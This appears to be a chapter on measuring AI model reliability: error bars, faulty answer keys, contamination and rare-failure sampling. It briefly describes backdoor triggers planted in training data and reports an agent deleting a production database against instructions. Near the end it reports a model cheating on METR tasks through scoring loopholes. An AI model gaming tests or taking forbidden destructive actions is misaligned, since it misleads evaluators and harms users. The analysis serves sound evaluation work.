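Imperfect oracles also do more harm. If 1 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, even a perfect model has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tests without an apparent failure. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If the same people labelled the training and test images and consistently mistook one disease for another, a model can learn the mistake and still pass the tests.

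Changes to the software also matter more, because under Littlewood's rule every retraining resets the count of clean tests to zero. A company that retrains its model every month and wants to claim fewer than one failure in ten thousand at 99 percent confidence needs 46,000 new clean tests each time. People checking one output a minute would need about 770 hours a month.

Hidden modes are also harder to find in a machine-learning model than in a conventional program. Someone could plant examples in the training data that teach a language model to give harmful answers whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A reviewer might notice the lines of code that check for the phrase in a program, but the model has no such lines. If the phrase appears in one in a million ordinary requests, a tester sampling from those requests would need about 3 million of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing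 it at least once.

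## Test sets as measurements of a model's error rate

Most learned models make mistakes often enough for testers to count them. If a model gets 194 of 200 test questions right, its test error is 3 percent. This figure estimates the expected loss *R(f)* on the distribution the questions came from, with the test set's answer key as the oracle. It matches the failure probability in use only if the set is large enough for luck to average out, the answer key is right, and users ask the same kinds of question in the same proportions. Adding more questions of the same sort helps only with the first of these conditions.

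### The standard error

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test set as a random draw from an infinite population of similar questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such draw to another. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 97 percent on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03/200) = 0.012, so the interval is 97 percent plus or minus 2.4 points. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.4 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, and measuring an error rate of 3 percent to within half a point takes about 4,500.

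This formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the CLT with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time.

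That is an average over all accuracies from 0 to 100 percent, and the formula does much worse for very good models. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of getting all of 100 questions right. The formula then gives an interval of zero width around an error rate of zero, which misses the true rate. For such a model, the formula's intervals contain the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

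Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives sensible results near 0 and 100 percent. With 6 errors in 200 questions, the Wilson interval for the error rate is 1.4 to 6.4 percent. With no errors, it is 0 to 1.9 percent, and the upper limit is close to the failure-free bound of 3/200, or 1.5 percent.

Miller also advises testers to compare two models question by question. Suppose model A makes 6 errors and model B makes 12 on the same 200 questions. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, B's error rate is 3 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If B also failed on all six questions that A got wrong, the margin shrinks to 2.4 points and A is probably better. If the two models never failed on the same question, the margin stays at 4.1. Readers can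 make this comparison only if the developers publish results for each question.

### Questions that come in groups

The basic formula also assumes that each question provides independent information. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's correction adds a term for related questions:

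SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) · Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here SE₀ is the uncorrected standard error, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the correction increases the standard error. For Anthropic's models on DROP, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

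*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many test sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates school maths problems from templates by varying the names and numbers. When each problem came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the test sets had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score only about half the time.

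A rule from survey statistics explains most of this. If each source supplies *m* questions and results from the same source have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. With ten variants of each template, the standard error is therefore 2.8 times what it would be if all the problems were independent, and 100 such problems give an estimate about as precise as 13 independent ones would.

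Coding tasks from the same project are much less alike. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation of the score only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. But a tester who had only those two projects could not have worked out the right correction from the results, because two projects are too few to estimate well how much projects differ. When Qiu tried a common method that resamples whole projects, its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time. Results from ten earlier systems on the same benchmark gave a good estimate of the correction for a typical new system.

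### Wrong answers in the answer key

None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such labels in ten popular datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, from 0.15 percent in a set of handwritten digits to 10 percent in a set of quick drawings. The true figures may be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that the program did not flag.

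If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, a set of 200 questions would have about six wrong labels. The model in the first example also had six answers marked wrong, and all six might be correct.

A faulty key matters most when the true error rate is low. Suppose a share *a* of the labels is wrong at random and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. A model with true error rate *ε* then has a measured error of

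*ε* + *a*(1 − *ε*).

The table shows the result if 3 percent of the labels are wrong.

| True error | Measured error | Share of counted errors that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |

Halving a model's true error rate from 20 to 10 percent greatly lowers the measured error rate. Cutting the true rate tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 percent, lowers the measured rate by less than a percentage point, which a tester with 200 questions could not distinguish from chance.

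Northcutt and colleagues also found signs that models learn the labellers' mistakes. On the mislabelled images, larger networks' predictions matched the original labels more often, and the corrected labels less often, than smaller networks' predictions did. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full benchmarks. But on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a small network would have outperformed a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had been 6 percent higher.

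### Platinum benchmarks

When models reach about 95 percent on a benchmark, developers often attribute the remaining errors to the answer key and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one about cows that mentions ten stalls and later twenty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100 percent should be possible.

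Faulty answer keys caused many of the models' apparent errors, but not all. Cleaning SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so 77 percent of the original errors came from the benchmark. The share was 48 percent on GSM8K, another maths set, and only 10 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to. Almost every model still made some real mistakes. For example, one 2024 model, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738.

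Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabelled 27 of 300 GSM8K questions, but the average model had made only about ten errors on the 300 before this cleaning. Models must therefore have given the expected answer to many of the faulty questions. They may have guessed what the question's writer meant or seen the answers in training.

If a model answered all 274 cleaned GSM8K questions correctly, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate on such questions is below 1.1 percent. Cleaning also makes the test less like actual use, because users send ambiguous and contradictory requests. A model that confidently answers these without asking for clarification may cause failures that a platinum benchmark cannot detect.

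### Audits of harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks are harder to mark correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in an open-source program and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project. Engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers looked at each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

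OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They were not a random sample, and the share of flawed tasks is probably much lower among the other 362. Still, the audit shows that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are flawed. A model that failed only on those would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

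OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken overall. It has an interest in this result because its own models are among those that fail these tasks. But a separate audit of the whole set, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks alone at 15 to 24 percent.

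Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The best model passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, or about 587. Even if it passed every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Subtracting the broken tasks from the failures would not give the true error rate, because some of the passes are wrong too.

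Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Of the 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed, according to systems-analysis.ru. After the update, scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. An earlier log of corrections, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, includes a sample problem with an error in its wording. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written but were marked wrong against the answer key.

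Auditors mostly look at questions that models get wrong, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This makes them more likely to find correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right, so their corrections tend to raise scores. Wrong answers marked right are more dangerous for a reliability claim because they hide failures.

### New test sets made the same way

Even with a perfect answer key, a score applies only to questions like those in the test. Recht and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

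Sampling error cannot explain a drop that large. ImageNet's original validation set has 50,000 images, so its 95 percent interval never extends more than 0.44 points either side of the score. The drop was at least 25 times that. Recht and colleagues attribute it to slightly harder images in the new sets, not to developers having tuned their models to the old test images.

The order of the models hardly changed, so a test set can rank models well even when it estimates their error rates poorly. The ranking may be all that developers need to choose between models, but a reliability claim depends on the error rate. If careful researchers who try to copy a test set can still shift the error rate by more than ten points, a company should expect at least as large a difference between a model's error rate on a public benchmark and its error rate on customers' requests.

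### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. In the simplest case, a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and has an error rate *ε* on the rest, so its measured error rate is (1 − *c*)*ε*. If the model has memorised 40 percent of the answers and fails on 10 percent of new questions, its measured error rate will be only 6 percent.

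SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks and their solutions come from public code. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which the project had added it. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much contamination raised the scores, because OpenAI gives no estimate of *c*.

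Answers can also leak during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The best protection against contamination is to keep some questions secret and compare the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the problems at least once in two runs, five of them from the secret set. That is 25 percent of the secret problems and 11 percent of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what contamination would produce. But with only eight solved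 problems, the comparison could miss a moderate advantage from OpenAI's access.

### From the benchmark to actual use

People may also use a model for tasks that resemble no benchmark. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite AI agents that failed in use after developers had judged them capable in internal tests. One deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. Such incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the same agents completed safely.

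Rabanser and colleagues therefore change the test conditions. They reword the instructions, reorder the fields in a data file or make a software tool return errors, and then divide the agent's accuracy under the new conditions by its original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.75. Using a broader set of measures that includes repeated runs of the same task, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The altered tests cover only the changes the researchers thought of, but they show whether a score depends on details that will differ in use.

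A language model's failures can be concentrated in one kind of input, like those of the postage program that mispriced every parcel to Ireland. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated many versions of a maths problem about juggling balls. For one small model, about 82 percent of the failures came from versions in which a particular fraction was 2/7. Suppose 2/7 appears in a tenth of the test problems and the model fails once in 1,000 problems overall. The model would then fail about once in 5,000 problems for users whose problems never include 2/7, and about once in 120 for users whose problems always do.

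## Repeated runs and rare failures in language models

Most benchmark scores come from one run of each question. With a language model, a single wrong answer could be bad luck or something that happens every time, and running the question again shows which. Repetition helps less with failures that occur once in 100,000 runs, because few testers can do enough runs to see them.

### Consistency and accuracy

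Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other, τ-bench, puts the agent in an airline customer service role, where it can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

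They calculated twelve metrics in four groups. The consistency metrics compare outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs. The robustness metrics are the accuracy ratios from their altered tests. The predictability metrics compare an agent's stated confidence with its results, and the safety metrics measure how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The overall score averages the first three groups but leaves out safety, because an average would hide rare but very harmful actions.

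Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models already handled tool failures well. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate much better, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Outcomes remained inconsistent for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

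To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share *p̂* of runs that succeed on each task and average

(2*p̂* − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that succeeds on 90 percent of runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. One that succeeds on half of them scores 0, and one that never succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent.

They did this to track reliability separately from capability. In their view, a weak agent can be highly reliable within its limits. They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but they write that current models are far from that and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The table compares three invented agents.

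| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds on 60% of runs of every task | 60% | 0.04 | 99% | 8% |
| Never succeeds | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first agent to the second because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks. The second is better if the operator can recognise a failed attempt and safely try again, as when a programmer runs tests on generated code, but an airline that has refunded the wrong passenger can't fix the mistake by rerunning the task. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of several runs succeed, which penalises both inconsistency and failure and would rank the third agent last.

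The formula has two weaknesses. With only five runs, a task whose true success rate is 50 percent scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs never split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance. The score can also fall when an agent improves. A task that an agent never completed in 2024, completed half the time in 2025 and always completes in 2026 would score 1, then 0, then 1. Some of the flat trend in consistency may therefore come from progress on tasks that agents used to fail every time. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, though, so this can't explain much of the slow overall trend.

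None of the twelve metrics is a failure probability in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that AI agents do not yet have an agreed definition of failure, a fixed distribution of tasks or stable operating conditions. They offer their metrics as a working substitute. Readers can still calculate a failure probability for one of these benchmarks by subtracting the accuracy from 1.

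### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Temperature controls how much chance affects each word a model writes. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, so in theory every run should be identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but the outcomes still varied. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the numbers. A busy server may change that order, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. One different word early in a task may lead an agent to a different web page and then to a different answer.

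In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) measured how temperature affects safety failures, such as complying with a request the model should have refused. Broadwater used Gemma 3N, a small Google model, to generate 100 answers to each prompt at each of three temperatures. About 5.5 percent of answers failed at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed only about a quarter of the failures.

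Broadwater reads the failures at temperature zero as evidence of random behaviour, but the average alone cannot show that, because a model that failed every time on 5.5 percent of the prompts would have the same average. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Broadwater gave four models about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. On some prompts, the models alternated between refusing and complying even with the same settings.

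When each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, 82 percent of the prompt-model combinations showed no failure. With up to 100 answers per prompt, some of the prompts that had looked safe produced failures. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability, although the two figures use different scoring rules.

### More repeats or more prompts

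Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk, which is true of individual prompts but not of the average over many prompts. If a prompt leads to a failure 5 percent of the time, three answers have a 14 percent chance of including a failure, while 100 answers have a 99 percent chance. Most such prompts will therefore look safe after three answers. But the expected number of failures in three answers is 0.15, or 5 percent, so averaging over many prompts with three answers each gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

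For measuring that average, new prompts are worth more than repeats. With *n* prompts and *K* runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure probability is

(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*,

where *B* is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to another and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs of a model that fails 10 percent of the time overall, always on the same tenth of prompts. One run each of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A hundred runs each of ten prompts gives 9.5 points, because the tester has in effect made only ten observations. Repeats are useful for finding out which prompts are dangerous, and whether a second attempt would help.

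### Why a rate of one in 100,000 takes ten million samples

Kim and colleagues wanted to tell a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time from one that is right 99.999 percent of the time. Over a million requests, the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 10. For a small failure probability *p*, the usual formula for the standard error implies that getting it down to *ε* takes about

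*n* ≈ *p*/*ε*²

samples. If *p* is one in 100,000 and the tester wants a standard error a tenth of that size, *n* is 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or ten million. Those ten million samples would contain about 100 failures, and it is the number of failures that determines the precision. Showing only that the rate is *below* one in 100,000 is cheaper, since 300,000 tests without a failure are enough at 95 percent confidence.

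The figure of ten million is based on the tester sampling inputs as often as they occur in use. If failures cluster in one part of the input space, the tester can sample more inputs from that part and adjust the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

### Sampling where the failures are

Kim and colleagues tested three small models on nine school-maths templates based on GSM-Symbolic, each with about 100,000 versions. A model answered each problem several times, and the researchers counted a failure if its most common answer was wrong. Using the most common answer filters out occasional errors and leaves those the model keeps making.

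The remaining failures were highly concentrated in problems with particular numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the model that failed mostly on 2/7 in the juggling problems, and the other two models had similar weak points. On a template about sweetened coffee, 86 percent of the failures of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from problems with a 1 in the ratio of sugar to water, where it kept converting unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons. On another template, 81 percent of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from problems with an area of 35, where it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

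To find such values without running every problem, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating the probability of rare events. It starts by giving every value of every parameter the same chance. The tester draws a batch of problems, runs the model and keeps the problems it failed. Values that are common among those failures then get a higher chance in the next batch. In each of ten rounds, Kim and colleagues moved only a tenth of the way towards the new chances, so that a few lucky or unlucky draws would not dominate. At the end, they mixed the original distribution back in to avoid neglecting any part of the input space.

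The final sample contains far too many failures, so each one has to count for less. If *P* is the original distribution, *Q* the new one and *M* the number of problems drawn from *Q*, the estimated failure probability is

(1/*M*) · Σ *f*(*z*) · *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*),

where *f*(*z*) is 1 if the model fails on problem *z* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose again that 2/7 appears in a tenth of the juggling problems, that the model fails on one problem in 1,000, and that 82 percent of the failures involve 2/7. In 10,000 ordinary draws, the tester can expect 10 failures. If *Q* draws 2/7 half the time, the tester can expect 41 failures with 2/7 and one without it in the same number of draws. Each failure with 2/7 counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the other counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted total is 8.2 + 1.8 = 10, so the estimate is still one in 1,000.

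The tester now has 42 failures instead of 10, but this only halves the runs needed for a given precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single failure without 2/7, which has a large weight. There could easily have been no such failures, or two. Kim and colleagues' actual savings in runs for this model and template were 2.4-fold to 5.4-fold.

Their largest reduction in the number of samples was 156-fold, for Gemini on the template with the area of 35, but this was an outlier. With the same share of the original distribution mixed in, the next largest reduction was 17-fold, and the median of the 52 results was just under threefold. A threefold reduction from ten million samples still leaves more than three million. The method reduced the number of samples most when failures were rare and the vote included many answers.

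The estimates distinguished models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 254 problems per million, Gemini on 328 and Qwen on 614.

### How far the method reaches

Despite the title *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated closely were one in 10,000 or higher. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to analyse. The method also needs some failures in a batch, since without them it has nothing to adjust. At the title's rate of one failure in 100,000, even their largest batches, of 100,000 problems, would contain only one failure on average. If a template has 100,000 versions, that rate could mean that the model always fails on a single version, which a tester could find by running them all.

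To limit computing costs, the researchers also used small models and, instead of generating new answers for every estimate, stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew from those repeatedly. The results therefore depend on the stored answers being typical. The vote also makes the model more reliable than it would be for most users, who see only one answer. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings without the vote, because random errors are harder to target. A vote among different models would help only where they don't make the same mistakes.

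Their problems were also drawn uniformly, and real users don't choose numbers that way. For a template, the tester could easily fix this by replacing *P* with the frequencies seen in use. Ordinary requests are much harder because the weights require the probability of each input under *P*, and nobody can calculate how likely a user is to send a particular email for summarising. Until someone can, the method mostly suits inputs that a program can generate.

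### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that never occurred during testing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so testers with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a request is to produce a particular harmful output, even if it has never done so. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or a fail because it can reveal a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure even when every test run succeeds.

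They extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in ten million, one in 1,000 has one above one in 100,000, and one in 10,000 has one above one in 1,000. Each tenfold drop in the share of requests goes with a hundredfold rise in the probability. If the pattern continues, one request in 100,000 will produce the harmful output more than a tenth of the time, although a test with 10,000 requests would probably not include one. (Their curve for the extremes is more refined than this straight line.)

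The researchers checked their forecasts and found that they could predict how often such requests would occur, even though none had appeared in the evaluation. But when they used a curve that assumed a bell shape for the logarithms of the probabilities, moderate errors at the extremes made the forecasts far too low.

The extrapolation has the same weakness as Butler and Finelli's straight line for remaining faults, because the pattern may not continue beyond the data. But Jones and colleagues could test it against further requests within days, while the other forecast would take 340,000 years to check. Jones and colleagues' method needs a specific output to look for, such as particular words in a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues' method finds any wrong answer that the oracle can recognise, but only after the model has given some wrong answers.

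### Success on long tasks

An agent that writes software may work through hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable. Its method, described by Kwa, West and colleagues in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is to record how long people need for each task, run the agents on the same tasks and fit a curve of success against human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself can run, as explained in eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

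A horizon of one hour at 50 percent is not much use to someone who needs the agent to succeed 99 percent of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Suppose that the agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of work, counted in human time. If its failure rate is λ per minute, it completes a task of *t* minutes with probability

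*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

This is the formula for software reliability at a constant failure rate, with human minutes in place of operating hours. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, then e^(−λ*h*) = 0.5, and *S*(*t*) can be rewritten as 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance on Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. For a required success probability *r*, the horizon is

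*h* · ln(*r*)/ln(0.5).

The horizon at 80 percent success is 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, and at 99 percent success it is about a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

METR's figures show a bigger drop than a constant failure rate would produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, while a constant rate would give an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considers this difference within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, and with a constant rate they would be only about three times shorter.

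The measured pairs depend on theory more than they appear to, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. The curve's formula is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets the steepness. With β = 1, the 80 percent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The table shows what three curves would imply for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task of about 4 hours |
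|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 51 seconds | 6% |
| METR's formula, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| METR's formula, β = 0.8 | 10 minutes | 11 seconds | 25% |

Estimates of the 99 percent horizon vary almost fivefold depending on which curve is used, and Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence. The true figure may be lower than all three estimates. Hamilton (2026) objects that the error rate on METR's curve approaches zero as tasks get shorter, when even the best systems make some random errors on tasks of any length. If an agent fails 2 percent of the time however short the task is, it has no 99 percent horizon.

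### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton fitted a different family of curves and found that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. An agent might settle into a task once it gets past the early steps.

Another explanation, which Ord had already noted in his first paper, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 320 minutes on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about an hour and its 80 percent horizon is 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, although its failure rate never falls during any task. The long tasks it completes are mostly of the easier kind.

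Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that no curve of this shape can distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs can help. At a constant failure rate, two runs of the same task both succeed with probability e^(−λ*t*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^(−2λ*t*), which is also the chance that one run would succeed on a task twice as long. This equality holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for their average if the mix is the same at every length. The length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be exactly half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task and more than half if it rises.

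In METR's published data, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, runs made at different times pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they did so for three of five models, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also cites a separate analysis in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant rate would make it four times shorter.

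This does not prove that agents get worse as a task goes on. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for a model, which would produce the same pattern. Runs may also share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the test equipment. Experiments on the same task at several lengths would be needed to settle the question. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, but its central argument about two runs is short enough to check by hand. For now, there is little support for the claim that agents' failure rates fall during a task, and neither a constant nor a falling rate is a safe basis for calculating a 99 percent horizon.

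### When the model cheats

All these calculations assume that testers know which runs succeeded. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in its scoring. Counting such runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported.

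| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | Predicted success on an 11.3-hour task, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 50% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 86% |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | More than 96% |

The failure probability for a task of about 11 hours could therefore be 50 percent or below 4 percent on the same runs. METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. The two larger horizons are also far beyond the range of its tasks, since only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

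Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for a reliability claim, because a customer who asks for a faster program and gets one that tampers with the timer has not received what they asked for. The resulting figure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Leaving the runs out probably makes the model look more reliable than it is, because cheating helps most on tasks it can't otherwise complete. Either rule applies only to the cheating that testers detect, so undetected cheating counts as success, even in the figure of 11.3 hours.

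## Reliability models built on an operational profile

A failure probability measured on a test set applies only to users whose tasks resemble that set. Musa's operational profile helps by giving each kind of task a probability. Testers often use a profile to choose their tests, so that each kind of task comes up as often as it would in use. They can also measure how often a system fails on each kind of task, then use a profile to calculate its failure probability for any mix of tasks without new tests.

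Suppose a share *q*ᵢ of a user's tasks are of type *i*, and the system fails on a share *p*ᵢ of them. The user's failure probability is then

*p* = Σ *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ.

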